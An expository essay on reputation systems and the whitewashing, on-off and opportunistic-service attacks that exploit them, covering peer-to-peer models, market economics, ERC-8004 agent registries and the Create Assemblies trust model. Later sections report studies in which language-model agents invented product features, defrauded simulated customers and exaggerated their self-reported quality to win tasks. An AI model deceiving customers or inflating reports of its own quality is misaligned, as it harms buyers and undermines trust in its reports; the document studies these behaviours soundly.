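File-sharing networks faced whitewashing early because registration was free and users had good reason to cheat. Feldman and Chuang, in *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, cite measurements of Gnutella in which about 70 percent of users offered no files in 2000 and 85 percent were free riders in 2005. Users both provide and consume files, and how well others serve them depends on their record as providers. A whitewasher takes files, provides none and changes its name before others refuse to serve it.

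Feldman and Chuang also summarise a model of why such networks survive at all. Each user has some level of generosity and contributes if it exceeds the cost of contributing. That cost is the inverse of the share x of users who contribute, because fewer contributors each carry more of the load. Suppose that generosity is spread evenly between 0 and G. Then the share of users whose generosity exceeds 1/x is 1 − 1/(xG), and in equilibrium

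x = 1 − 1/(xG)

The share of users who contribute is 89 percent at G = 10, 72 percent at G = 5 and 50 percent at G = 4. Below G = 4, the equation has no solution and the network collapses.

An operator can sustain a network of less generous users by giving free riders worse service, but free riders can avoid this by rejoining under a new name. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2004), in *Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems*, therefore examined a penalty on all newcomers. The penalty significantly degraded the network's performance only when user turnover was high, which agrees with the table above.

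How much distrust is needed to deter whitewashing depends on what users know about one another. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang had whitewashers play against users of tit-for-tat, who cooperate at first and then copy their partner's last move. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. The tit-for-tat players keep only private records, so a whitewasher is always a stranger to them and gets 5 every time.

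Cooperating with strangers only half the time does not protect tit-for-tat players from whitewashers. The whitewasher's average falls to 3, but the tit-for-tat players' average with one another falls to 2.25, because they too begin as strangers and a first-move defection leads to retaliation in later rounds. Feldman and Chuang prove that whitewashers win whenever the probability of cooperating with strangers is above zero. Tit-for-tat resists them only if each new identity costs more than (5 − 3)/w, where w is the chance of another round. At w = 0.9 that is 2.22, somewhat more than the gain from cheating once.

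Shared records make distrust more effective. Feldman and Chuang also modelled a population in which players help those known to have helped others, and help strangers with probability p. Whitewashers always win if p is at least one half, and honest players may need p to be much lower to win. Suppose that 90 percent of players are honest, everyone knows their records, players gain three times as much from receiving help as they lose by giving it, and w is 0.9. In the model, honest players can then win only if p is below 0.27. Honest strangers therefore go without help more than 73 percent of the time, even when no whitewashers remain.

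Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, looked for a less wasteful policy. They simulated a network in which, at first, a third of the users always served others, a third never did, and a third returned service in proportion to what the other user had given. Those that never served changed their names after every transaction. When the reciprocating users always served strangers, cooperation collapsed. When they never served strangers, cooperation survived if everyone shared records, but it failed with private records because no two users could start cooperating. It also failed with shared records if no users served unconditionally at the start.

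Their third policy serves strangers with a probability equal to the ratio of services that strangers have recently provided to services they have consumed. Each user tracks this ratio over a window of about ten services. If the ratio is 1, one stranger that takes without giving lowers it to 0.83, a second to 0.70 and a third to 0.60. When records were shared, this policy did as well as refusing all strangers until about a tenth of the users were leaving after every round. It did much better than refusing all strangers when records were private. Honest newcomers benefit from the policy when there are few whitewashers, but they are less likely to be served when many whitewashers arrive at the same time.

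### Taking the money and starting again

These models treat cheating as a fixed gain. In a market, the gain depends on how much business the provider has attracted, and a good reputation attracts more. Gatta and colleagues model this for a provider that can restart under a new identity.

The provider's reputation has two parts, a score and a maturity, both between 0 and 1. The score follows the same kind of update rule as before. Maturity measures how much recent evidence supports the score, and grows as the provider does more business. Together they determine the demand v, the value of the business that customers entrust to the provider in one period. Demand is zero if either part is zero, and a better score raises it more when maturity is higher.

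In every period the provider makes one choice. If it stays honest, it earns a fee φ on each unit of demand, pays for whatever quality it decides to deliver, and keeps building its reputation. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of everything entrusted to it, pays a restart cost κR and continues from a much weaker position. The temptation function subtracts the value of honesty from the value of cheating:

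temptation = [θv − κR + β × V(after cheating)] − [φv − cost of quality + β × V(after honest service)]

V is the most the provider can earn from a given position on, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period's earnings. The provider cheats when the result is positive. This is the reset condition with the proceeds of the final fraud added.

A better reputation increases v, which appears on both sides. It increases what the provider can steal today, and it also increases the fees that the provider gives up by stealing. Gatta and colleagues find out which effect is larger by letting the score and the maturity change very slowly. One extra unit of demand is then worth θ once to a cheat, and φ in every period to an honest provider, which adds up to φ/(1 − β). Temptation grows with reputation if

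θ > φ / (1 − β)

Their numerical work uses θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.06. At β = 0.95 the right-hand side is 1.2, so a better reputation makes the provider more reliable, but at β = 0.9 it is 0.6, and a better reputation makes cheating more attractive. β is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so a provider with infrequent customers is riskier.

For β = 0.9, the demand above which a provider cheats can be calculated by hand. The restart cost is 0.05, and a restarted provider has a demand of 0.01 out of a maximum of 1. In the limit of slow change, permanent honesty at demand v is worth 0.6v. Cheating is worth 0.7v − 0.05 now, plus 0.0054 for the small business that follows. The two are equal at v = 0.446, and the provider cheats above that.

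In this example, demand is the square root of the product of score and maturity. A provider with a score of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 has a demand of 0.3 and stays honest. A second provider with the same score and a maturity of 0.5 has a demand of 0.67 and cheats. A customer who looks for a high score and a long history would prefer the second provider.

However, even at full demand, cheating is worth only 0.655 and honesty 0.6, so a modest penalty for cheating would make honesty the better choice.

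Gatta and colleagues compare a provider that continues under its old identity after a fraud, with a lower score but most of its maturity intact, with one that has to restart with both near zero. For any fixed view of what future positions are worth, a provider that has built up a reputation finds cheating at least as attractive when it can keep the old identity, because it keeps more of its business. When they solved the full model numerically, cheating was generally the best choice in fewer positions if the provider was forced to restart.

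This does not make easily replaced identities a safeguard. In both cases the market determines what happens to the identity, whereas a whitewasher chooses for itself. It will keep the old name while that still brings in customers and drop it once a new one would do better. Having both options can only increase the temptation to cheat. The comparison does give operators a reason to display proof of a fraud prominently on the account, so that a long record cannot hide it.

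**Adding a stake.** The provider can also be required to lock up an amount κS for each unit of demand, which it loses if it cheats. Locking up capital costs an honest provider a × κS per unit, since the money could have earned something elsewhere. If one looks only at the current period and ignores the cost of quality, cheating pays when

(θ − κS) × v − κR > φv − a × κS × v

The temptation is greatest at the largest possible demand, v(1,1). Solving for κS there gives what Gatta and colleagues call the myopic staking threshold:

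κS = [θ − φ − κR / v(1,1)] / (1 − a)

With θ = 0.5, φ = 0.05, κR = 0.1, v(1,1) = 1 and a = 0.02, the threshold is 0.35/0.98, or about 0.357. A provider entrusted with $1,000 would therefore have to lock up about $357. If it cheated, it would keep $500, lose the $357 and pay $100 to restart, for a net gain of $43. If it stayed honest, it would earn $50 in fees and pay $7 for the locked capital, also a net gain of $43.

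The myopic formula ignores future earnings. An honest provider keeps its customers, so the stake it needs is usually smaller than the formula gives. In the worked case with β = 0.9 and a = 0.03, the formula gives a stake of 61 percent of demand, but about 8 percent is enough in the slow-change limit when future earnings are counted. The cost of quality, which the formula sets at zero, raises the stake needed, because a provider that has to spend money to serve well saves that money when it cheats. The model also assumes that a provider that cheats always loses its stake, which requires somebody to notice and prove the fraud.

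A larger stake can be counterproductive. If a exceeds 1 − β, so that locked capital is expensive compared with the provider's impatience, raising the stake increases temptation for providers with very high demand. In the slow-change limit, this never turns an honest position into a cheating one as long as a is lower than the fee rate. Gatta and colleagues also prove that a provider that always stays honest invests less in quality when the stake is higher, because it earns less from each additional customer. They conclude that an operator should set the stake no higher than necessary.

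Gatta and colleagues solved the full model by computer on a grid of 300 by 300 positions. Higher stakes generally reduced the number of positions in which the provider gained by cheating, as did a higher β. The slow-change formula matched the computed boundary almost exactly when each update moved the score and maturity 0.1 percent of the way to their new values. The match worsened as updates grew faster, up to 20 percent. At those speeds temptation no longer changed in a single direction as reputation rose, and could increase or decrease depending on the provider's position. The earlier examples used f = 0.9, which corresponds to updates of 10 percent, so the simple rule about θ and φ is only a rough guide for them.

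### What identities cost on ERC-8004

The registries that prompted this model provide data on how cheap an identity can be. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* covers all registrations and feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registries' launch to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
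| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged for coordinated Sybil behaviour | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose scores these reviewers affected | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

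Most registered identities do nothing. On Ethereum, 2.6 percent of the registration transactions created 48.3 percent of the agents, with up to 182 in a single transaction, and 1 percent of the wallets owned 58.5 percent of the agents. Some of this concentration is innocent. One account on Base registered 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, as a platform would when it signs up its users. The table therefore shows that identities are cheap to register, but not how many providers used a new one to escape a bad record.

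Distrust of newcomers does not help against whitewashing when a returning cheat can cheaply buy a false reputation. The registry prevents an agent's owner from rating that agent, but the owner can open another address, and any other address can rate the agent without having bought anything. A whitewasher can therefore give its new identity a good record on the first day. On Base this costs about a thirtieth of the nine-cent average payment that Ramji and colleagues measured.

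A consumer also cannot rely on the average of an agent's ratings, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating and one extreme entry can move the average to almost any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have lowered that mean to zero. An attacker could ruin an honest rival's average this way, and the rival might then have to re-register under a new identity.

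ERC-8004's designers left scoring and the filtering of reviewers to services built on top of the registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that the expected system for judging reviewers did not yet exist.

### Raising the cost of a new identity

An operator can start newcomers well below the threshold. With f = 0.9, a threshold of 0.6 and a starting score of 0.3, a newcomer needs six good services to become eligible. A whitewasher that cheats once per identity then cheats on one request in seven, whereas it could cheat on one in three under its old name. The provider therefore gains nothing by whitewashing, unless it serves six small orders and then cheats on a large one.

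Consumers who follow the threshold will not give the newcomer those six orders, so the operator has to reserve some requests for newcomers or discount their services. If newcomers work for nothing, and each service costs them three quarters of its normal price, as in Kerr and Cohen's market, they spend four and a half times the price of an order before their first sale. At a profit of a quarter of the price, an honest provider needs 18 paid orders to recover this. Free work is still better than idleness by Friedman and Resnick's argument, since it at least benefits consumers.

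An entry fee charges newcomers their dues openly, and no value is lost if the operator distributes the proceeds among existing participants. Friedman and Resnick note that some people would then stay only to collect the payments, and that people who stay briefly would never get their money back. If the operator keeps the proceeds instead, the fee will exclude some people whose participation would have done no harm.

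The right entry fee is hard to set when players differ in wealth. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a fee reduces a poor player's payoff by its full amount, but a wealthy player's by only a hundredth of that. If 10 percent of players leave each round, the fee must be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from cheating for a gain of 1. A poor player expects to earn only 10 over its whole time in the group, so it would never join. A fixed fee in a market has a similar problem. It deters only frauds smaller than the fee, and honest sellers of cheap goods find it hardest to pay.

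Instead of charging newcomers a fee, a system can require a bond, which honest participants get back. A bond is easier on honest newcomers, although they still need the money at the start. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because a bond requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

**Verified identity.** If everyone has to register under a legal name, a cheat cannot easily return. But members of a support group for people with AIDS, for example, may need to keep their illness from acquaintances. Friedman and Resnick therefore propose anonymous "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which each person can obtain only once for a given community.

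An intermediary issues the identifiers without learning which one belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method, called a blind signature, with an envelope. The applicant puts a letter with the chosen pseudonym into an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies this signature onto the letter. The applicant takes out the letter and has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen.

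Ordinary identifiers can remain available, but everyone treats their holders as cheats. Honest newcomers then choose permanent ones, and others can trust them from the first day, which restores full cooperation in the model without any dues. Newcomers still have to prove their identity to the intermediary, which excludes people without suitable documents. The intermediary must also keep its promises, and cheats can still persuade relatives or friends to apply for them.

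Operators also have to decide how much one identifier should cover. If it covers all online auctions, a seller's fraud is visible on every site, but observers can also link activities the seller wanted to keep separate. If each site has a separate identifier, a banned seller can move to another site with a clean record. Permanent identifiers do not prevent the on-off attack, because the provider keeps the same name throughout.

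## Why the attacks depend on being chosen for a good score

On-off, opportunistic-service and whitewashing attackers all give up profit or pay for a new identity to have a good score. They recover that loss only if a good score earns them more than a bad one. If consumers ignore scores when they pick a provider, a good score usually earns no more than a bad one, and all three attacks then earn less than plain cheating.

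### What a score is worth

Suppose a provider earns m on a good service and a larger amount g on a bad one. Let V(T) be the future profit it can expect when its score is T, and let d be its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to profit one step later. When a request arrives, good service brings in m now plus d × V(after good), and bad service brings in g now plus d × V(after bad). Good service is therefore worth its cost only if

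d × [V(after good) − V(after bad)] ≥ g − m

The right-hand side is the profit the provider gives up today, and the left-hand side is what the better score will earn it later.

The score T affects V only through how other people respond to it, mainly how many requests they send. Gatta and colleagues prove that a better reputation never lowers V in their model, and it can raise V only by increasing demand.

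Now suppose that every provider gets n requests per period, whatever its score. Take any plan that includes a good service and replace that service with a bad one. The provider gains g − m on the spot, and its later requests stay the same because no consumer looks at the score. The same is true of every other good service in the plan, so the most profitable plan is to cheat on every request. Its value is

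V = n × g / (1 − d)

T does not appear in this formula, so V is the same at every score. The left-hand side of the inequality is therefore zero, so good service never leaves an attacker better off. The on-off attacker gains nothing later from its good phases. The opportunistic attacker has no reason to watch its score, because no score is too low to cheat at. The reset condition for whitewashing, V(s₀) − C > V(s), becomes −C > 0, which is false for any positive identity cost C.

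So the attacks gain nothing compared with cheating all the time. They can still earn more than honest service does.

This result does not depend on the forgetting factor, the newcomers' starting score or the discount factor. It also holds without random choice, as in Create Assemblies, where consumers do not choose providers at all.

### The same provider under two selection rules

A numerical example shows the effect of changing the selection rule. Under score-based selection, only providers that meet the eligibility threshold of 0.6 get requests, 10 each per period. Under random selection there is no threshold, and every provider gets 10 requests per period. A provider earns 1 on a good service and 3 on a bad one. The system updates scores once per period with f = 0.9. Newcomers start at 0.65, and a new identity costs 5.

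One bad period lowers a newcomer's score to 0.585 and ends its business under that identity. A newcomer with two good periods has a score of 0.717, and it can then cheat for one period and still have 0.645. The table gives the average profit per period. In the middle column, newcomers must first work for two unpaid periods that do not count towards their score.

| Strategy | Threshold | Threshold, with two unpaid periods for newcomers | Random selection | Share of paid services that are bad |
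|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Two good periods, then a bad one | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33% |
| Always bad, same identity | 30 once, then nothing | 30 once, then nothing | 30 | 100% |
| Always bad, new identity every period | 25 | 8.3 | 25 | 100% |

With a threshold, the attacker's best strategy depends on the cost of re-entering under a new identity. Whitewashing earns the most when that cost is 5. Alternation earns the most when it is above 13.3, or when newcomers have to work unpaid.

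With random selection, alternation still earns 16.7 and whitewashing 25, but an always-bad provider now earns 30 without protecting its score. The attacker's profit therefore rises from 16.7 to 30, and all of its services are bad instead of a third. Where re-entry is cheap, consumers lose less from the change because a whitewasher was already cheating them every time.

When a good score brings in requests, providers have a reason to manipulate it, but the prospect of losing those requests also discourages them from giving bad service. An operator that stops choosing providers by score removes both the reason for manipulation and this deterrent.

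### Why a threshold still leaves something to protect

Choosing evenly among all providers whose scores are above a threshold might keep the restraint and remove the attacks. A provider then gets 10 requests per period whether its score is 0.65 or 0.95, so it seems to gain nothing from the higher score.

But V still rises with the score, because a provider with a higher score can cheat more often before it reaches the threshold. At 0.95, it can cheat for four periods in a row, earning 80 more than an honest provider, and still have a score of 0.623. At 0.65, it loses its place if it cheats once.

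The inequality shows how this leads the provider to alternate between serving well and cheating. Cheating for a whole period brings in an extra 20. Suppose that d is 0.95 and the provider cannot return under a new name. At a score of 0.65, it would lose all its future business by cheating. That business is worth about 340 if it serves well now and then repeats a cycle of one bad and two good periods, so it serves well. Its score is now 0.685, and it can cheat without the score falling below 0.6. Another good period would only postpone the cheating. The extra 20 from cheating next period is worth 19 today, so it cheats now.

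Lowering the threshold weakens both the attack and the restraint on cheating. As calculated earlier, a provider that watches its score can cheat on a share of requests between f − threshold and 1 − threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, that is 60 to 70 percent, and the provider earns between 22 and 24 per period. As the threshold approaches zero, the provider can cheat on almost every request.

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analysed an extreme case of a threshold. In their model, there are no courts, and buyers can judge a product only after they have bought it. Buyers choose at random among the sellers that have never cheated. If a seller cheats one buyer, all the others hear about it and never buy from that seller again.

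All sellers in good standing have the same chance of a sale, so a longer good record brings no advantage. A seller will still be honest if the profits it would lose by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. Klein and Leffler stress that perfect communication among buyers does not guarantee honesty. Suppose a good product costs 10 to make, a shoddy one costs 6, and competition has pushed the price down to 10. Honest selling earns no profit, so a seller loses nothing if cheating drives its customers away, and it cheats. To keep sellers honest, buyers must therefore pay more than the good product costs to make. Klein and Leffler compare this extra payment to "protection money".

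Such a price attracts new sellers. Klein and Leffler argue that sellers then compete by spending on assets that work as collateral because they lose their value if the seller cheats, such as an expensive sign with the firm's name on it. The spending continues until new entrants can expect no more than a normal return.

Klein and Leffler's market has no on-off attacks because a seller who cheats once loses all future business. They assume that a seller cannot come back to the same industry under a new name, and that sellers control quality exactly, so honest ones never fail by accident. Few online markets meet these two conditions.

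### Rewards other than requests

A good score can be valuable even if it brings in no extra requests. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied a market in which a good reputation raises the price a seller can charge. In the basic model of the earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), every seller sells exactly one unit per period, whatever its reputation. A seller's reputation is the quality it delivered in the previous period.

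Let c be the cost of a good product, c₀ the cost of the worst product that anyone can sell, and r the interest rate per period. A seller that cheats and leaves earns p − c₀ once. An honest seller earns p − c in this period and in every later one, which is worth (p − c) × (1 + r)/r. Honesty pays at least as well if

p ≥ c + r × (c − c₀)

If honest service costs the seller 10, cheating costs 6, and the interest rate is 5 percent, the price has to be at least 10.20 for honesty to be as profitable as cheating. At that price, a cheat earns 4.20 once, and an honest seller earns 0.20 per period, which has the same present value.

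Newcomers have to start at 6, the price of the worst product. If they could charge more, a "fly-by-night" seller could enter, sell one shoddy product at a profit and leave. An honest newcomer therefore loses 4 on its first sale and recovers this through the later premiums of 0.20. The initial loss is another form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick derived.

Shapiro also considers reputations that change slowly. If the old reputation keeps a weight of f at each update, r/(1 − f) replaces r in the formula. At f = 0.9 the premium is ten times as large, and the price rises from 10.20 to 12. A slow score changes little after one bad product, so each point of reputation has to be worth more. A separate article, *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro, 1982), makes the more general point that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after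 a delay.

An operator that wants to make scores worthless to attackers would therefore have to look at everything that depends on them:

- **Price.** Consumers may pay more to a provider with a good score, even if an algorithm assigns the provider at random.
- **Fees and collateral.** A platform may charge reputable providers a lower commission or ask them for a smaller deposit.
- **Access.** A good score may open up sensitive data, better tools or larger jobs.
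- **Bans.** A rule that expels providers below a score of 0.3 is an eligibility threshold of 0.3 under another name.
- **Influence over other scores.** Some systems give more weight to ratings from members with high scores, which lets such a member promote accomplices or harm rivals.

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), a design for markets of AI agents, proposes that an agent's record should decide which tasks it gets, what data and tools it can use, how much collateral it posts and how strictly others check its work. If tasks were assigned at random, a good record would still be rewarded in the other three ways.

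Small rewards do not bring the attacks back, however. Suppose selection is random, but a provider with a score of at least 0.6 earns an extra h on each service, for example through a lower fee. In the example above, the always-bad provider still earns 30, because its score is below 0.6 after the first period. The whitewasher always has a newcomer's score of 0.65, so it earns 25 + 10h, which is more than 30 once h exceeds 0.5. Alternation earns 16.7 + 10h, which is more than 30 once h exceeds about 1.3. Whitewashing returns first because getting a new identity reduces earnings by less than two periods of good service do.

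Influence over other scores is worth nothing if no score in the system affects anyone's income. But anyone can read the feedback in the ERC-8004 registries, so a provider in a market with random assignment may still maintain a good record to use elsewhere.

### How strongly selection has to respond

When selection falls between random choice and a strict ranking, a provider with a higher score gets somewhat more requests. Suppose a provider with score T gets N × T^k requests per period, where the exponent k measures selection sensitivity. k is zero if consumers ignore scores and one if requests are proportional to scores.

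If the score changes slowly, a provider that serves well on a share G of its requests has a score close to G. Its profit per period is

N × G^k × [G × m + (1 − G) × g]

A patient provider that cannot change its identity chooses the G that makes this as large as possible, which is

G = k × g / [(k + 1) × (g − m)]

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With m = 1, g = 3 and N = 10, the results are:

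| Selection sensitivity (k) | Most profitable share of bad services | Profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14.1 |
| 1 | 25% | 11.3 |
| 2 or more | 0% | 10 |

Mixing good and bad service is therefore the best plan only at intermediate values of the sensitivity k. The provider always cheats when k = 0 and is always honest when k is 2 or more. In general, honesty is the best plan if k is at least g/m − 1, so a market in which cheating is very profitable needs a very high sensitivity.

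Research on recommendation algorithms has reached a similar conclusion. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, modelled producers who compete for recommendations on a platform like YouTube. The platform recommends producers with a good record more often, at a learning rate η, and makes a share γ of its recommendations at random. Hu and colleagues prove that a producer's effort in equilibrium cannot exceed

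[η × (1 − γ) × β / (1 − β)]^(1/(c − 1))

when many periods remain. Here β is the discount factor, and c, which is greater than 1, describes how fast the cost rises with effort. With η = 0.01, β = 0.9 and c = 2, effort is at most 0.09 if γ is close to zero and at most 0.045 if half of the recommendations are random. An effort of 1 would cost as much as a recommendation earns. The limit approaches zero as recommendations become entirely random or stop responding to the record.

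Standard learning algorithms lower their learning rate η over time, so quality fades even though the platform keeps track of it. Hu and colleagues found that punishing producers for low quality can keep effort from fading. Producers in their model spend effort whether or not the platform recommends them, which makes good quality harder to sustain than in a market where providers work only on request.

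Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins (2023), in *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, obtained a more encouraging result for online labour markets. Their workers receive no bonus for quality and want as many tasks as possible for as little effort as possible. Esmaeili and colleagues describe a class of selection rules under which workers give essentially their best performance in equilibrium. One such rule usually picks the worker with the best record and occasionally picks one at random. Unlike the producers in Hu and colleagues' model, these workers do not discount the future, which probably explains much of the difference between the results.

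Steep selection also increases the reward for faking a score. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) describes a simulation with ten AI agents, three of which exaggerated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a router sent each task to the agent with the highest self-reported score, those three received every task and the average quality was 0.55. Random assignment gave 0.68, and assignment by true quality gave 0.95. So when providers write their own scores, consumers can do better by ignoring them.

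### Experiments with people and language models

Bolton, Loebbecke and Ockenfels (2007), in *The Interplay between Competition and Feedback in Online Trading Networks*, tested the link between seller selection and honesty in a laboratory. Buyers sent money to sellers, who could ship the item for a profit of 15 or keep the money and earn 35. Each buyer saw the seller's complete shipping record. In one version, the computer randomly matched each buyer with one seller, whom the buyer could only accept or refuse. In another, the buyer could choose between two sellers at the same price.

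When buyers met a new seller every time, letting them choose between two sellers raised the rate at which sellers shipped by 21 percent. Sellers without competitors also had a reason to protect their records, since buyers could refuse to deal with them. The 21 percent is therefore the effect of adding competition, and a market in which nobody saw the records might have done much worse.

Sellers shipped far less in the last few of the 15 rounds. Bolton and colleagues conclude that sellers had built their reputations for profit and stopped doing so when a reputation was no longer useful.

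In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with language models that wrote product listings for a simulated shop. Under competitive pressure, the models invented product features in 63 to 80 percent of listings even when their instructions told them to be honest. They invented features freely when their reputation stayed high whatever they wrote, but much less often when buyers' complaints lowered their reputation and sales.

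The models had help working this out. After a merchant's score dropped, it received a short note asking it to reconsider what might have caused the loss. Yang and colleagues gave other merchants a placebo note at the same moments and found that the reminder alone did not explain the change.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran 16-round markets in which four GPT-5.1 agents acted as experts who diagnosed a problem and sold a treatment, and four acted as customers. In some markets, customers could recognise an expert they had dealt with before, so experts could build a reputation. This had only small and inconsistent effects on fraud.

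The customers mostly looked for low prices, so an expert with a record of fraud lost little business. This fits the argument that reputation restrains providers only if it affects who gets the work. But everyone also knew that the market would end after round 16, and in theory this alone makes reputation useless. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Attackers the argument does not fit

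The argument that reputation restrains a provider assumes that the provider is patient. If one offence ends all its business, as in Klein and Leffler's market, a provider stays honest only if m ≥ (1 − d) × g, where m is its profit per period from honest service, g is its one-time profit from cheating, and d is the weight it gives next period's profit relative to this period's. With m = 1 and g = 3, d must be at least 2/3. A provider that expects to close soon has a lower d and cheats anyway.

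Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers know when a seller will close, they expect it to cheat in its last period and refuse to pay for quality then. The seller then has no future sales to protect in the period before, so buyers expect cheating there too, and the same reasoning continues back to the first period. If buyers know only that sellers will close at some point, but not when, a price above cost can still keep sellers honest.

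The other half of the argument, that the attacks gain nothing when selection ignores scores, does not require the attacker to be patient, but it does assume that the attacker wants as much profit as possible. Providers with other motives may behave differently. Erlei and Meub instructed some of their experts to care about the customers' earnings or about fairness, and these experts rarely cheated, with or without a reputation to protect, so random selection does not make every provider cheat.

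An attacker may also look like an on-off attacker without caring about its score. If bad service pays more on some requests and good service on others, a provider under random selection serves each request in whichever way pays more. Its record mixes good and bad service, but it doesn't provide the good service to rebuild its score.

Some attackers want to do one large harm, such as stealing valuable data or causing a crash. Losing future business does not deter them, so no reward for good conduct will keep them honest. If consumers choose the provider with the highest score, such an attacker can serve them well until it has that score, then wait for its target.

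Random selection makes this preparation useless, but the attacker may still get the target by luck. With 100 providers and one valuable request per period, it has a 1 percent chance each period and an even chance of being chosen at least once within 69 periods, without having to provide any good service in the meantime.

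## Create Assemblies: a trust model in which consumers do not choose

Create Assemblies (CA) is a trust model in which providers, rather than consumers, decide who serves. Its designers claim that it resists on-off, opportunistic-service and whitewashing attacks, for the reason explained in the previous section.

In *A biologically inspired computational trust model for open multi-agent systems*, Lygizou and Kalles (2024) tested a version of CA for networks of software agents that belong to different owners and can join or leave at any time, two years after introducing the model. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (April 2025) revises the algorithm and makes the claims about attacks. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model*, published in *Applied Sciences* in May 2025, has an abstract that describes the same new algorithm and assessment of attacks.

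### How a provider decides

The name comes from the brain, where connections between neurons grow stronger with use and bind groups of neurons into "assemblies". In CA, each provider keeps a similar connection to each consumer for each task. The connection has a weight w between 0 and 1, which stands for the provider's chance of doing the task successfully. A request goes through these steps:

1. The consumer broadcasts the request to all providers in its vicinity, stating the type of task and the quality it needs.
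2. Each provider looks up its weight for this consumer and this task. If it has none, it takes the average of its weights for the same task with other consumers. If it has never done the task for anyone, it starts at 0.5.
3. The provider turns to the request for which its weight is highest. It does the task if w is at least 0.5 and nobody else has done it yet.
4. The consumer rates the result, and the provider works out from the rating whether it succeeded.
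5. The provider updates the weight.

After a success, the new weight is

w = min(1, w + α × (1 − w))

and after a failure it is

w = max(0, w − β × (1 − w))

The factors α and β control how fast the weight rises and falls. Both are 0.1 in all the simulations.

One sentence in each paper reverses the condition for step 3, requiring that the weight not exceed the threshold. The pseudocode requires a weight of at least 0.5, and the worked examples in the 2025 paper use that rule.

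A provider that is new to a task starts with its weight w for a consumer exactly at the threshold of 0.5, so it always makes a first attempt. If it succeeds, w rises to 0.55. If it fails, w falls to 0.45, and the provider turns down that consumer's next request for the same task. It also turns down every new consumer who asks for the task, because their weights start from its average, which is now 0.45. It gets another chance if it does an easier version of the task well enough to have met the harder version's requirement. It then raises that consumer's weight for the harder version back to 0.5.

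The weight is a trust score in the sense used so far, except that each provider stores its own. Consumers do not exchange opinions about providers. According to Lygizou and Kalles, this has the advantages that a provider can take its weights along when it moves to another network, consumers do not have to reveal what they think of others, and there are no recommendations to falsify.

### A provider that classes itself as bad

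Every provider in the simulations offers the same service. Its performance on each occasion is a number between −10 and 10, which is also the consumer's gain or loss. Tasks differ only in the quality the consumer asks for:

| Quality requested | Performance needed |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 10 |
| Good | 5 or more |
| OK | 0 or more |
| Bad | −5 or more |
| Worst | −10 or more |

A consumer first asks for perfect service. If no provider has served it after one second, it asks for good service, and so on through the lower levels of service.

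*A biologically Inspired Trust Model* describes how the 2024 algorithm handles a bad provider, one whose performance lies between −10 and 0. The provider tries a request for perfect service, fails, and refuses such requests from then on. It then fails another consumer who wants good service and refuses those requests too. At the OK level, it may perform at exactly 0, which counts as a success. If this happens on its first attempt, its average weight rises to 0.55. It then fails three more consumers before the average drops to 0.4995 and it stops.

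The 2025 algorithm shortens this process. A provider classes itself as bad when its latest performance was zero or less, and keeps that label until it performs above zero. While it has the label, it sets its weight to 0.45 for every request at the OK level or above, and so turns them all down. The bad provider in the example now stops after its first failure.

A provider with a weight of 0.99 drops to 0.45 after a single harmful service, whatever its record. This catches sudden faults quickly, but it also penalises decent providers for an occasional bad service. The simulations include "ordinary" providers, whose average performance lies between 0 and 5, with a standard deviation of 2. One with an average of 2.5 performs at zero or below on about 11 percent of its services by chance. After each of these, it can take only requests for bad or worst service, and must do one of them well to lose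 the label. Consumers lower their requests that far only when nobody has served them at a higher level, so an ordinary provider in a neighbourhood with plenty of good ones could wait a long time for such a request.

The label also leaves the worst service level open to truly bad providers. They always succeed at that level, so they always accept those requests. The consumer then receives a harmful service that counts as a success, because the simulations assume that any consumer can manage with lower quality.

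### The claims about attacks

*A biologically Inspired Trust Model* covers eleven kinds of attack, with a sentence or two of argument on each of the three discussed here. For all three, it argues that a better reputation or a new identity does not improve a provider's chances of getting a request, because consumers do not choose providers.

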